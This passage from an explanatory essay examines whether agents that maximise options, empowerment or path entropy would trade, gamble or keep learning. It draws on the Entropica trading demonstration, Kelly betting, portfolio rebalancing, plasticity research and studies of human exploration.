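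Price changes are a more serious problem, because the two budget sets may then overlap without either containing the other. A shopper with £100 in a town where rice costs £2 and oil £5 can buy more rice than one with £100 in a town where the prices are reversed, but less oil. Sen describes how many of the major modern famines happened when food was fairly plentiful, because groups such as landless labourers, herders and fishermen could no longer obtain it with what they had to exchange. A herder who lives by trading animals for grain may have as many animals as last year and still starve if each animal now fetches a third as much grain.

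Large holdings are worth less than their market price suggests, because selling them pushes the price down. Suppose the founder of a company has 100 million shares priced at £10, and each sale of 10 million lowers the price by 5 per cent. Selling all of them in ten lots brings in about £800 million, not £1 billion. Large purchases push prices up, so a very rich buyer's budget set grows more slowly than the formula predicts. Gaining control of a company can also make an owner's options jump. A 51 per cent stake costs only slightly more than a 49 per cent stake at the quoted price, but it usually lets the owner choose the directors.

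Some options need things that money can't buy, or can buy only in part. The simplest example is time. Someone who can afford fifty concerts this month but has only ten free evenings can go to ten, and having more money wouldn't change that. Knowledge also takes time to acquire, so buying a Japanese textbook today won't enable someone to read a Japanese newspaper tomorrow.

Health affects how much a person can do with what they own. Sen points out that two people with identical bicycles differ greatly in how freely they can get about if one of them is disabled, and that someone with a fast metabolism needs more food, and so more income, to be equally well nourished. He also notes that in 1984 South Africa had an income of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. This comparison shows how badly a country's average income can predict whether its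 people will live long enough to use their options. South Africa shared its income very unequally under apartheid, so these averages can't be used to conclude that wealth failed to help the people who had it.

Legal standing can matter more than any sum of money. Foster imagines a graduate called Jill who would like to be a civil engineer but lives in a society that keeps women out of the profession. More money would not let her in. A trading program is even worse off, because the money it manages belongs to somebody else, who can withdraw it. An agent that maximises options would therefore sometimes behave differently from one that maximises wealth. If each were in prison and could go free by paying a fine of half its savings, the first would pay, while the second would stay unless it expected to earn the money back.

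## Whether an agent that maximises options will buy low and sell high

The evidence that trading follows from maximising options is a clip in a promotional film. Wissner-Gross showed the film in his November 2013 talk to demonstrate Entropica, the software that applies the causal entropic force. In the transcript on Amara, a subtitling platform, the narrator says that Entropica worked out by itself how to buy low and sell high, trading a "simulated range traded stock", and that its assets grew exponentially. A range-traded stock is one whose price moves between a floor and a ceiling. The narrator doesn't give a starting sum, trading costs or a rate of return, or compare the result with a simpler strategy.

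The trading demonstration isn't in the published paper, where Wissner-Gross and Freer mention wealth only in a sentence about possible applications. They promised to release their general-purpose simulation software, and *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* (Hewitt, 2013) reported within days that a demo version was available from the author's website. Neither source mentions a trading example. Nobody appears to have published code, price data or results for one, or to have repeated the demonstration. Inside Science reported that a company founded by Wissner-Gross was already exploring commercial uses in economics, which may be why the details stayed private. The programmer dyth tried to reimplement only the particle in a box.

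In May 2013 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in a *New Yorker* article (reposted by the blog phymath999, 2014). They argued that chess, language and stock trading rely on different principles, and that whether the right behaviour appears depends on how each simulation is set up. The science writer Philip Ball had defended the paper, but was less impressed when he saw the film. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) asked whether Entropica had really made money or had only done reasonably well in a simple simulation of a market. The film's narrator uses the word "simulated", which suggests the latter.

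The clip therefore can't settle much. Whether an agent that maximises its options would trade depends on the price, the agent's horizon and how it measures options.

### A price that follows a known pattern

Suppose a share's price alternates between £50 and £100 at every step, for ever. An agent with £100 buys two shares at the low price and sells them for £200 at the high one. Each cycle doubles its wealth, so after ten cycles it has about a thousand times what it started with.

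We can test whether an agent that maximises its options will buy low and sell high by giving it money to spend at the shop that sells rice and oil. It can afford 541 bundles with £100 and 2,081 with £200. At each step it can buy shares, sell shares, go shopping or wait, and it chooses the action that leaves the most bundles attainable by its horizon.

With a horizon of two steps, the agent never buys a share. It would have time to buy and sell, but not to spend the proceeds, so buying would leave it with no rice or oil. With a horizon of three steps, it can buy shares at £50, sell them at £100 and still reach the shop, so it buys. When the price is £100 it sells, because by the next step the shares will have lost half their value. The agent therefore buys low and sells high, although it has been told nothing about profit.

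The agent also accumulates money but never spends it on goods for its own use, like the hiker who stays at the summit. Each time it has cash and the price is low, its planning horizon has moved forward, so another round of trading would make still more bundles attainable.

Trading costs mean the agent needs a longer horizon. If the price rises by £1 a step and selling a share costs £3, the agent must hold a share for at least four steps to make a profit. Including a step to spend the money, it needs a horizon of six steps.

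The agent also needs a model that includes the pattern, because a price is low to a trader only in comparison with what it will probably do next. If the agent expects the price to stay at £50, two shares are worth no more to it than the £100 they cost. If it expects a falling price to keep falling and a rising one to keep rising, it will buy high and sell low.

Whoever built the simulation in the film kept the price within a range, so a price near the floor has more room to rise than to fall. For the four mechanical demonstrations, Wissner-Gross and Freer calculated the force from the simulated system's own dynamics. If the trading program worked the same way, it started with a perfect model of the price and did not have to discover the range.

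A trader who doubles their money each cycle places orders about a million times larger after twenty cycles. In a real market, orders of that size would push the price up as the trader bought and down as the trader sold, which would shrink the profit. The exponential growth in the film suggests that the simulation either left this effect out or ended before it mattered.

### A price that nobody can predict

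Some agents will sell after a rise and buy after a fall even when the price has no pattern. A thought experiment from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, uses a coin that doubles your money on heads and halves it on tails. The average return is 25 per cent a toss, but one head and one tail leave you where you started, so if you stake everything each time, you can expect no long-run growth.

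An investor could keep half their wealth in cash and half in a share whose price doubles or halves in this way. If they start with £100 and the price doubles, they have £150, of which £100 is in shares. To return to equal halves, which investors call rebalancing, they sell £25 of shares. If the price halves instead, they have £75, of which £25 is in shares, and they buy another £12.50 of shares. Each step multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.75, so a rise and a fall together multiply it by 1.125, which is growth of about 6 per cent a step.

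Holding half in shares gives the highest possible average growth in log-wealth. Since the number of affordable bundles, in bits, rises roughly in proportion to log-wealth, an agent that maximises those bits would also hold about half and rebalance. However, the trades themselves explain little of the growth, as two steps from a starting sum of £100 show:

| What the price does | All in shares | Half in shares, no rebalancing | Half in shares, rebalanced |
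|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles twice | £400 | £250 | £225 |
| Doubles, then halves | £100 | £100 | £112.50 |
| Halves, then doubles | £100 | £100 | £112.50 |
| Halves twice | £25 | £62.50 | £56.25 |
| Average wealth | £156.25 | £128.13 | £126.56 |
| Average growth per step | 0 bits | 0.080 bits | 0.085 bits |

Rebalancing pays when the price returns to where it started and costs money when the price keeps moving in one direction. On average, rebalancing leaves the investor slightly poorer than doing nothing, because it moves money out of an asset with a positive average return. Almost all the improvement in growth comes from holding some cash at the start.

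Cuthbertson, Hayley and colleagues (2016), in *What Does Rebalancing Really Achieve?*, make this argument against a large financial literature that credits rebalancing with "buying low and selling high". They use a standard approximation, in which an investment's long-run growth is its average return minus half its variance, a measure of how widely returns spread around their average. Suppose a share has a variance of σ² and an average return of σ²/2, so its long-run growth is zero. A portfolio kept half in cash and half in the share has half the average return, σ²/4, but only a quarter of the variance, so it grows at σ²/4 − σ²/8, or σ²/8. The calculation does not require the price to fall back after a rise.

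Cuthbertson and colleagues show that a portfolio that is never rebalanced starts with the same growth rate of σ²/8 as a rebalanced one and loses it gradually as its mixture drifts away from equal halves, so the rebalancing trades are not the source of the growth. In 100,000 simulations, the rebalanced portfolio finished ahead less than 70 per cent of the time over horizons of up to a century. It becomes almost certain to be ahead only after several thousand years. The trades themselves make money only when prices tend to reverse, and they lose money when prices tend to keep moving in the same direction.

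So an agent that rebalances buys after falls and sells after rises, but it does this to control its risk, not because it expects the price to turn. It still needs to know roughly how the share behaves to choose the right mixture, although Thomas Cover's universal portfolio can approach the best fixed mixture using past prices alone. Volatility alone doesn't make rebalancing profitable. If the share were equally likely to gain or lose 50 per cent at each step, its average return would be zero. The half-cash investor would lose about 3 per cent a step over the long run, and an agent that maximised log-wealth would hold none of the share.

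### Whether the agent gambles

Other measures of options would make the agent buy that share. Suppose the agent stakes a fraction *f* of its wealth on a fair bet that gains or loses 50 per cent of the stake. The bet multiplies its wealth by 1 + *f*/2 or 1 − *f*/2. The average logarithm of this multiple is ½ log₂(1 − *f*²/4), which is highest when *f* is zero, so an agent that maximises expected log-wealth stakes nothing.

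With two goods, the number of affordable bundles is roughly proportional to the square of wealth. The average squared wealth after the bet is 1 + *f*²/4, which rises from 1 if the agent stakes nothing to 1.25 if it stakes everything. An agent that maximises the expected number of bundles therefore stakes everything. The other agent counts the same bundles but takes the logarithm of their number before averaging over the possible results of the bet.

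The shop gives exact figures. An agent that stakes £100 ends up with either £50, enough for 146 bundles, or £150, enough for 1,186.

| What the agent maximises | Keep the £100 | Stake the £100 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wealth | £100 | £100 | Either |
| Average number of bundles | 541 | 666 | Stakes |
| Average bits of bundles | 9.08 | 8.70 | Keeps |
| Average reward from the best bundle, as in POWER | 0.998 | 0.996 | Keeps |
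| Capability-based power, ζ = 1 | 9.08 | 9.38 | Stakes |
| Capability-based power, ζ = 2 | 9.08 | 8.67 | Keeps |
| Path entropy, if it then buys a bundle at random | 9.08 | 9.70 | Stakes |

The figures for POWER assume that each bundle has its own random reward between 0 and 1. An agent with 541 bundles can already expect to find one close to the maximum, so winning the bet would add little, less than losing would take away. For capability-based power, each bundle is a goal. If the agent bets, it is certain of affording 146 of them and has an even chance of affording another 1,040. The exponent ζ sets how heavily unreliable goals are discounted, and the agent takes the bet if ζ is below about 1.4.

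Empowerment is a logarithm by definition, so an agent that averages its empowerment over the two results will refuse the bet. How strongly it refuses depends on when it has to choose what to buy. If it chooses after seeing the result, staking the money gives it 8.70 bits. If it must order a bundle in advance, and gets nothing when it can't pay for the order, the capacity falls to 7.47 bits, equivalent to a reliable choice among only 177 bundles. This is because expensive orders that go through only half the time add little to the capacity.

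How an agent scores ruin also affects which bets it takes. An agent that maximises expected log-wealth will never stake all its money on a bet it could lose, however good the odds, because it scores ruin as minus infinity. An agent that counts bundles in bits scores ruin as 0. If it looked no further than its next shopping trip and had to choose between staking its whole £100 on a chance to double it and not betting, it would bet if the chance of winning was above 82 per cent. A longer horizon would make it more careful, because losing everything would also prevent it from making later trades.

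### Path entropy and the attraction of volatile shares

The agent that maximises path entropy takes the fair bet because the toss adds one bit of entropy. Kappen showed that the force Entropica is supposed to apply is zero when random shocks are the same size everywhere, but a trader's shocks grow with the amount invested. If a share typically moves 2 per cent a day, someone with £1,000 in it gains or loses about £20, and someone with £2,000 about £40.

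Kappen's own formula gives the entropy of a step from the variance of its jolt. If an agent with wealth *W* keeps a fraction *f* in a share whose typical movement is σ, then the entropy of the next step, in bits, is

s = log₂(σ *f* *W*) + a constant

Doubling the agent's wealth adds one bit to every step, so path entropy is now higher when the agent is rich than when it is poor, and the force pushes towards wealth. Trading is therefore an easier case for the theory than the particle in a box. But in the formula, doubling the share's volatility or the fraction of wealth held in it also adds exactly one bit to every step.

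Looking further ahead restrains the agent, because large random losses and gains reduce its average log-wealth at later steps, and with it the entropy of those steps. Suppose the share has an average return of zero and typically moves by 20 per cent a step. Adding up the entropy over a horizon of *T* steps, and using the same approximation for growth as before, gives a best fraction of

*f* = √(2 / (*T* − 1)) / σ

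The agent keeps all its wealth in the share at a horizon of 51 steps, and still keeps half there at 201 steps. An agent that maximises log-wealth keeps none in the share at any horizon.

The result also depends on how the programmer records wealth. If the state contains the logarithm of wealth instead of the number of pounds, a 2 per cent movement is the same size at every level of wealth. The *W* disappears from the formula, and the agent no longer has a reason to get richer. It is still rewarded for volatility, with nothing to offset that reward, so it puts everything into the most volatile share available. The entropy of a continuous quantity generally depends on the scale used to measure it, and the scale used in the trading demonstration has not been published.

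An occupancy agent rewarded only for varying its actions would trade differently. With plenty of money, it would have no reason to prefer buying, selling or waiting, so it would choose among them more or less at random. A bankrupt trader can only wait, so it can't vary its actions and gets no reward. The agent would therefore start to trade carefully as its money ran low, much as the occupancy agents in the grid of four rooms head for food when they are hungry.

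### Kelly's gambler

John Kelly of Bell Labs found an exact connection between information and wealth. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmakers hear them. The teams are equally matched, and the gambler can bet at even money, so a winning stake doubles. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler bets everything on each game and doubles their money every time, a growth rate of 1 bit per bet.

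Suppose instead that the tip is right 90 per cent of the time. Betting everything still gives the highest average wealth, since each bet multiplies the average by 1.8. After ten bets the average is 357 times the starting sum. But a single wrong tip leaves the gambler with nothing. The chance of that happening within ten bets is 65 per cent, and a gambler who keeps betting everything is certain to go broke eventually.

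Kelly therefore has the gambler bet a fixed fraction ℓ of their capital each time. If *q* is the probability that a tip is right and *p* the probability that it is wrong, the long-run growth per bet is

G = *q* log₂(1 + ℓ) + *p* log₂(1 − ℓ)

This is highest when ℓ = *q* − *p*, which here is 0.8. A right tip multiplies the gambler's capital by 1.8 and a wrong one by 0.2. The growth is then

G = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + *q* log₂ *q* = 0.531 bits per bet

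Ten bets most likely bring nine right tips and one wrong, which multiplies the gambler's capital by about 40. The growth rate of 0.531 bits per bet is also the capacity of the light switch that fails one time in ten. The two figures match because, as Kelly proves, the best growth rate at fair odds equals the mutual information between the results and the tips.

Kelly uses the logarithm because bets compound, not because of how much the gambler values money. Each bet multiplies capital by some factor, so the logarithms of these factors add, and over many bets their average settles down to its expected value. With probability one, a gambler who bets the fraction of capital that maximises this expected value eventually gets ahead of anyone using a different fixed fraction and stays ahead. The argument requires reinvestment. Kelly says that a gambler who could bet only a dollar a week, without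 reinvesting the winnings, should bet the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. Kelly also accepts that, for a game with a fixed end, the best stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune.

This makes log-wealth a reasonable objective for an agent that will trade for a long time, whether or not it cares about options. An agent that maximises the number of bundles it can afford, measured in bits, follows nearly the same policy for a different reason. With two goods, each bet on a tip that is right 90 per cent of the time adds about 1.06 bits of affordable bundles, twice the growth in log-wealth.

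### Two channels in opposite directions

The light switch and the wire have the same capacity but carry information in opposite directions. An agent sets the switch and the lamp responds, and empowerment measures information flowing in that direction. On Kelly's wire, the input is the result of the game and the output is the tip that reaches the gambler. The gambler cannot influence the game, so their empowerment over its result is zero.

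A match-fixer can both influence results and predict them. If the players follow the fixer's instructions nine times in ten, the fixer has 0.531 bits of empowerment over each result. By betting on the intended winner, the fixer can also make their money grow at 0.531 bits per bet. Someone who could predict the results equally well without influencing them could earn just as much from the same bets.

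Abel and colleagues use the term plasticity for the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. They show that plasticity is empowerment with the agent and environment swapped, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. Plasticity is close to Kelly's channel, but it doesn't depend on whether the observations are accurate. A gambler who always bets on the team named in the tip has 1 bit of plasticity per bet, even if the tips are worthless, because the tip completely determines the choice of team. Kelly's growth rate depends both on how well the tip predicts the game and on the gambler's willingness to act on it.

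Whether an agent that maximises empowerment would pay for such a wire depends on which definition of empowerment it uses. The original open-loop definition, which *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) restates, assigns no value to tips that have yet to arrive. Under a closed-loop definition, the agent can plan to bet on whichever team the next tip names, so the wire increases its expected wealth and therefore the bundles it can expect to afford.

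Kelly's results also help explain why easy profits don't last. If the odds on an outcome are too generous, people keep betting on it until the odds fall, and Kelly thought something similar probably happens in stock market speculation. A share that reliably alternated between £50 and £100 would attract buyers at £50 and sellers at £100 until the gap closed. An agent that maximises options would face plenty of competition, since trading is nearly always among the first uses people try for new AI algorithms, as Wissner-Gross remarks in the essay for Edge. Fees reduce the profit further. With a tip that is right 90 per cent of the time, betting is worthwhile only if a winning pound returns more than £1.11, including the stake.

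### What the trading depends on

The film's claim that Entropica traded without instructions may well be true, but the agent's objective could have produced that behaviour only in a suitable set-up. Either the price must follow a pattern the agent can predict, or the average return must be high enough for a mixture of shares and cash to grow. The agent's horizon must also be long enough to include the profit and some use for it.

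The agent must also count wealth, or the things wealth can buy, among its outcomes. Suppose its score covers only the share price, and its orders are too small to affect that price. Its empowerment is then zero whether it is rich or bankrupt, so it has no reason to trade, however predictable the price is. Counting holdings is an obvious choice for a designer who wants the agent to trade, just as counting inventory is for one building an agent for a survival game.

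Changing the price series would show which objective a trading program was following. If a share's price had no pattern and its average return was zero, an agent that maximised the number of bundles it could afford, measured in bits, would keep its money in cash, while one that maximised path entropy would keep buying the share because it is volatile, and would probably lose most of its money over many steps.

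## Whether such an agent will keep learning without being told to

An agent that buys a share at £50 because it expects to sell at £100 has to know that the price alternates, and in most worlds nobody gives it that knowledge. Proponents expect it to find out for itself. Their argument has two premises:

1. An agent that knows more about its world can control more of it.
2. The agent's objective counts how much it can control.

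If both are true, the agent has a reason to seek knowledge. It gets most of its knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, so it would learn online, meaning while it acts rather than in a separate training phase.

Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* treats curiosity as a subgoal of empowerment. The agent it describes starts by learning how its own body works. Cannell expects the agent to seek surprise at first, then control, and finally to exploit the control it has.

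### Does knowledge give control?

Learning raises an agent's empowerment on average. Suppose a switch either controls a lamp perfectly or does nothing, in which case a coin toss sets the lamp, and the agent thinks both equally likely. From the agent's point of view, the lamp will match the switch three times in four, which gives it 0.19 bits of empowerment. If it tests the switch until it is sure, it will end up with 1 bit half the time and 0 bits the other half, or 0.5 bits on average. Capdepuy showed that knowing more about the context never lowers average empowerment, so an agent can't expect to lose empowerment by such a test. But if it is already certain that a dead switch works, it expects to learn nothing from a test, so it has no motive to run the one that would correct its mistake.

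In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that an agent which learns an accurate causal model of the world will necessarily increase its empowerment, and that increasing empowerment will lead to a more accurate model. Both halves have exceptions. Someone who learns that the moon causes the tides can't move either, though a sailor can use the knowledge to time a voyage. Learning what a distant star is made of may not have even that kind of practical use.

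However, *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) points out that agents often control their surroundings well with little understanding of them. Many reinforcement learning programs learn which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what they will see next. The paper adds that trying to understand everything could distract an agent and leave it with less control. So the argument that such an agent will keep learning supports only curiosity about things the agent could use.

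### The lock and the password

The second premise depends on what "control" includes. Suppose a safe has ten two-way switches, and only one of their 1,024 settings opens the door. The agent has time to set all ten switches, and its score depends only on whether the door ends up open or shut.

Under the original definition, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit before it knows anything about the code, because one of its possible action sequences opens the door, the others don't, and the formula takes the maximum over all of them. Learning the code leaves the score at 1 bit, so the agent has no reason to learn it.

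If the measure counts only what the agent knows how to do, the capacity is about 0.0005 bits. Any code the agent tries has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, so trying to open the safe has nearly the same result as leaving it alone. Learning the code raises the capacity to 1 bit.

Suppose the code is written on a note in a nearby drawer. The agent doesn't know what the note says, but it can work out that reading it will bring the score to 1 bit whatever the code is. Whether it opens the drawer depends on how it uses the score:

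| What the agent counts | Score before reading | Score after reading | Does it read the note? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible action sequence | 1 bit | 1 bit | It has no reason to |
| What it knows how to do, planning as if its knowledge will never change | 0.0005 bits | 1 bit | Only by chance |
| What it knows how to do, planning for what it will learn | 0.0005 bits | 1 bit | Yes |
| What it could do after learning | 1 bit | 1 bit | It stays near the note but need not read it |

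Gregor and colleagues recommend something close to the last row. They say that an agent gains nothing from a theoretical ability it can't learn to use, and that it should aim for states where it expects to have the most control after learning. This explains why an agent would move towards places where it can learn something useful. But if that expected control is the whole score, an agent beside the drawer already has that score before it reads the note. A short horizon would change this. If the horizon leaves time to set the switches but not to read the note first, the agent can raise its score only by reading now.

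The motive in the third row is the most dependable. It requires the agent to treat its own knowledge as part of its state, so that reading a note counts as moving to a better state, just as walking out of a dead end does. Yiu and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning researchers usually don't include an agent's internal model in the state.

Cannell illustrates the same problem with a cryptocurrency password. Some fairly short sequence of characters, typed into the internet now, would give you control of billions of dollars. If every sequence counts as an option, that money is as much yours as the money in your bank account. Cannell proposes that the agent model its own future actions as the product of a limited physical computation. According to the essay, deriving curiosity from empowerment also seems to require such a self-model.

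Without the note, an agent could still open the safe by trying every setting, which would take about 512 attempts on average. Guessing a Bitcoin key is impractical because there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and at a billion guesses a second the search would take more than 10⁶⁰ years. An agent that counts what it could learn to do within its horizon would therefore count opening the safe, if the horizon is long enough, but not gaining access to the money.

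### Starting from nothing

An agent that plans for what it will learn needs some idea of what there is to learn, which an untrained agent doesn't have. Its model predicts much the same vague result for every action in every place, so it estimates its empowerment as close to zero everywhere and can't use that estimate to choose what to do.

The agent's assumptions about places it hasn't tried then matter a great deal. One natural convention is to treat every outcome of an untried action as equally likely. That makes unexplored places look uncontrollable, so an agent that followed its estimates would avoid them. Hadi's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, a set of notes from a March 2026 talk, describes a related experiment in which agents chose between two slot machines. Agents that started with low expectations stuck to one machine, while those with high expectations tried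 both and had more influence on what they saw.

Practising skills gives an untrained agent something to improve. In a grid world where one move in five was followed by a random push, Gregor and colleagues gave an agent 30 numbered skills that at first meant nothing. The agent picked a number at random and moved around, and a second program then guessed the number from where the agent had stopped. The agent received more reward when the guess was confident and right, so it learned to finish each skill in a different place. If the program could always identify all 30 skills, the score would be log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. This objective does make the agent learn online. However, ending a skill somewhere new brings little reward until the guessing program learns to recognise the place, which discourages the agent from going far.

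Ji and colleagues combine this kind of practice with a search for better starting points. In each episode, one policy moves the agent to a state estimated to be empowering, and the agent then practises a randomly chosen skill from there. The data from this practice improves the estimates, which then lead the agent to better places to practise. This is a sensible solution, but the designers decided when the agent should practise and programmed it to choose skills at random. Cannell likewise assumes that an untrained agent will begin with random actions or with behaviour copied from human data.

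Researchers have long disagreed about whether empowerment leads to exploration. In 2010 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that earlier work had given agents an accurate model of their world, and that seeking empowerment would not motivate an agent to build one. Salge and colleagues said that empowerment is not designed for exploration, but speculated that an agent would have to improve its model to control what it senses. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) tested whether empowerment leads to exploration, using small grid worlds where an agent earned a reward only for finishing a task.

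They added a bonus to that reward. The "curious" agent's bonus was larger when what it saw was hard to compress, a sign that it was new. The other agent's bonus was based on empowerment. It had two predictors of the next observation, only one of which knew which action the agent had taken, and the bonus was the difference between their errors. Each agent had ten training runs per task. The table gives the average number of steps, in millions, before it was succeeding consistently:

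| Task | No bonus | Curiosity bonus | Empowerment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Fetch a ball from behind a locked door in a corridor | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The empowerment bonus helped greatly in the three rooms, though less than curiosity did. It was the best of the three in the corridor, and in the remaining task the differences were not statistically significant. This mildly supports the idea that seeking control leads an agent to explore. All the agents were also trying to earn the task's reward, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would learn with empowerment as its only objective.

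### Plasticity and the limit on doing both

To learn, an agent must let its observations affect it. Abel and colleagues, who call the influence of observations on actions plasticity, prove that an agent can't have the most plasticity and the most empowerment over the same period. Here empowerment means the effective kind, which depends on how the agent behaves. The sum of the two is the mutual information between the agent's actions and its observations, which can't exceed the entropy of either sequence. So, over any one period:

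empowerment + plasticity ≤ the most bits that the actions or the observations could carry, whichever is smaller

An agent with two actions and two possible observations has roughly 1 bit per step to divide between controlling what it observes and learning from it. If it uses the whole bit for control, it can't learn anything from its observations that it didn't determine itself.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss sets the light. The lever works more reliably in each room to the right, and in the last one it controls the light completely. A mouse that maximises empowerment settles in that last room. If the coin gradually becomes biased, the mouse will never find out, because nothing it sees there depends on the coin. The mouse might learn a great deal on the way to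 the last room, but it would stop learning once it arrived.

The limit itself doesn't rule out learning, because it applies to a single period and an agent can alternate between influencing its world and responding to it. According to Hadi's notes, Abel described effective exploration as causing varied outcomes and then changing in response to them. An agent well below the limit can also increase its influence and its responsiveness at the same time.

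Plasticity is also an imperfect measure of learning. Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in a fully deterministic world, because the agent's actions fully determine its observations. An agent that maps every corridor of a fixed maze has learned a lot, but its plasticity is zero. Abel and colleagues suggest that measuring how observations influence beliefs or memories could avoid this problem.

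Maximising plasticity can also lead an agent to pure noise, so it doesn't ensure that the agent learns anything useful. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* derives a method for maximising plasticity and tests it in a grid with two rooms. In one room the agent can move freely, while in the other every action sends it to a random cell. The agent heads for the random room, where it can react to something unpredictable at every step. In a simpler world with two states and two actions, the method produces an agent with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

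The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested another objective in the discussion that Hadi records. She said children seem to seek gains in empowerment rather than a high level of it, since a toy bores them once they have mastered it. An agent with this objective would leave the last room, where it has nothing more to gain. The designer would have to subtract losses as well as add gains, or the agent could raise its score by forgetting a skill and learning it again.

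In *Agent-centric learning* (2025), Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues propose applying empowerment to the agent's own knowledge. Their agent keeps a library of small programs and scores the library by how many different libraries the agent could reliably turn it into. In a game like Minecraft, they expect an agent that maximises control over its surroundings to build a fortress suited to the local forest, and theirs to learn building techniques that would also work in a desert. They report no experiments. The library could fill with trivial settings, a new form of the useless dial, so they first select programs that have helped with a task. Their agent would learn because its objective refers directly to knowledge, which is close to telling it to learn.

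### A proof about an ideal agent

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, approach the connection from the opposite direction, starting with AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience, gives each a weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. A variant, Self-AIXI, avoids the exhaustive search by learning to predict its own actions, and under suitable conditions its performance approaches AIXI's.

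Their argument uses an estimate known as variational empowerment, which they write as

variational empowerment = empowerment − the gap between the agent's policy and the best policy

As Self-AIXI learns, the gap between its policy and the best one shrinks to zero, and the estimate rises until it equals the empowerment term. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal learner maximises empowerment, and that it would seek power partly out of curiosity, not only as a means to reward. They assume that the agent gives the true world some probability from the start, has unlimited computing power and memory, and can approximate empowerment in a manageable way.

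Even with these assumptions, the result is weaker than the title. If empowerment is 5 bits and the gap is 2, learning raises the estimate from 3 bits to 5, but the agent has no more control than before. Suppose the highest reward is in a pit with no way out. The best policy is to enter the pit, and Self-AIXI will learn to do so. The gap will then be zero, and so will the agent's empowerment. The proof also doesn't show that an agent whose only objective is empowerment would learn, since Self-AIXI learns in order to get more reward.

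### A portfolio that learns by growing

In investment, growing richer and learning online can be the same procedure. Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, published in 1991, needs no forecast and no theory of how prices behave. It works like dividing money equally among a thousand managers, each of whom keeps a different fixed fraction in a share and the rest in cash, rebalancing at every step. No money moves between managers, but the holdings of those with good fractions grow faster and become a larger part of the total. Cover's method does this for every possible fraction at once.

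Suppose the portfolio starts with half its money in a share that doubles or halves at each step. If the price doubles, the fraction in the share rises to 56 per cent, because the managers who held more of it now have more money. If the price halves instead, the fraction falls to 44 per cent. Ten doublings in a row would raise it to 83 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating beliefs on evidence, with each manager's money acting as the weight on a hypothesis about the best fraction.

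With two assets, the method guarantees that after *n* steps you have at least 1/(*n* + 1) of what you would have had with the best fixed fraction, chosen in hindsight. If the share doubles at each of ten steps, £100 becomes about £18,600. Keeping everything in the share would have made £102,400, which is 5.5 times as much and within the guaranteed limit of 11. The shortfall in growth is at most log₂(*n* + 1)/*n* bits per step, which falls from 0.35 bits after ten steps to 0.01 after a thousand. The guarantee holds for any sequence of prices, but the calculation leaves out trading fees.

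An agent that maximises log-wealth, or the number of bundles it can afford, measured in bits, would have good reason to use this method if it didn't know how prices behave. But learning is unusually easy here for two reasons. Prices arrive whatever the agent does, so it gets information without giving anything up, whereas an agent at the safe must spend time trying settings. The method also learns only which fixed fraction is best. If the share alternates between £50 and £100, the best fixed fraction grows the agent's money by 12.5 per cent per cycle, but the method will never learn the pattern, which would let the agent double its money each cycle.

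### What people do

People explore without being told to, and researchers have studied whether they do it to gain control. Some of the earliest evidence comes from experiments in the 1970s, described by Yiu and colleagues, in which Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib. Babies as young as three months learned to kick to make the mobile move. In similar studies, babies kept producing an effect after they had largely stopped looking at it, and they smiled when their own actions caused it but not when it happened independently. A more recent study found that infants alternate between kicking and lying still, which gives them less movement to watch but shows them what their kicks do.

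In 2023 Franziska Brändle and colleagues analysed 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game in which players start with four elements and combine them into up to 720 objects. Players favoured objects they could use to make many further objects. This preference disappeared in a version that hid what the objects were. The players had therefore judged which objects would be empowering from their existing knowledge of the world, which an untrained agent lacks.

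Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared people with artificial agents in the survival game Crafter. Twenty-four adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal or visible score. The researchers measured how many of the game's milestones, such as making a pickaxe, the players reached. They also trained agents for a million steps each, rewarding them for varied states, for novelty or for the milestones.

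Adults explored further than the agents rewarded for variety or novelty, and children did about as well as the novelty agents on most measures. Adults who reached more milestones also scored higher on empowerment, variety of states visited and information gained. The same was true of children, except that their milestones did not correlate with information gained. The researchers suggest that children try many actions that have no effect, which adds to the information they gain but brings them no closer to a milestone.

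These correlations don't show that the players were seeking empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues calculated empowerment from the effects each player had already seen and summed it over all the game's states. A player who learns to make a pickaxe has seen a new action work, which tends to raise both scores, whatever the player's motive. The researchers also didn't train an agent to seek empowerment, because the computation was too demanding.

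Yiu and colleagues tested preferences more directly, with 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults. Participants watched three machines turn a star into another star. One always made a star of the same size, one made a star whose size matched the slot the original went into, and one made a star of random size. If the slots are the actions and the sizes are the outcomes, the machine with matching slots offers log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment, and the other two offer none. The random machine's sizes vary just as much, but the choice of slot doesn't affect them.

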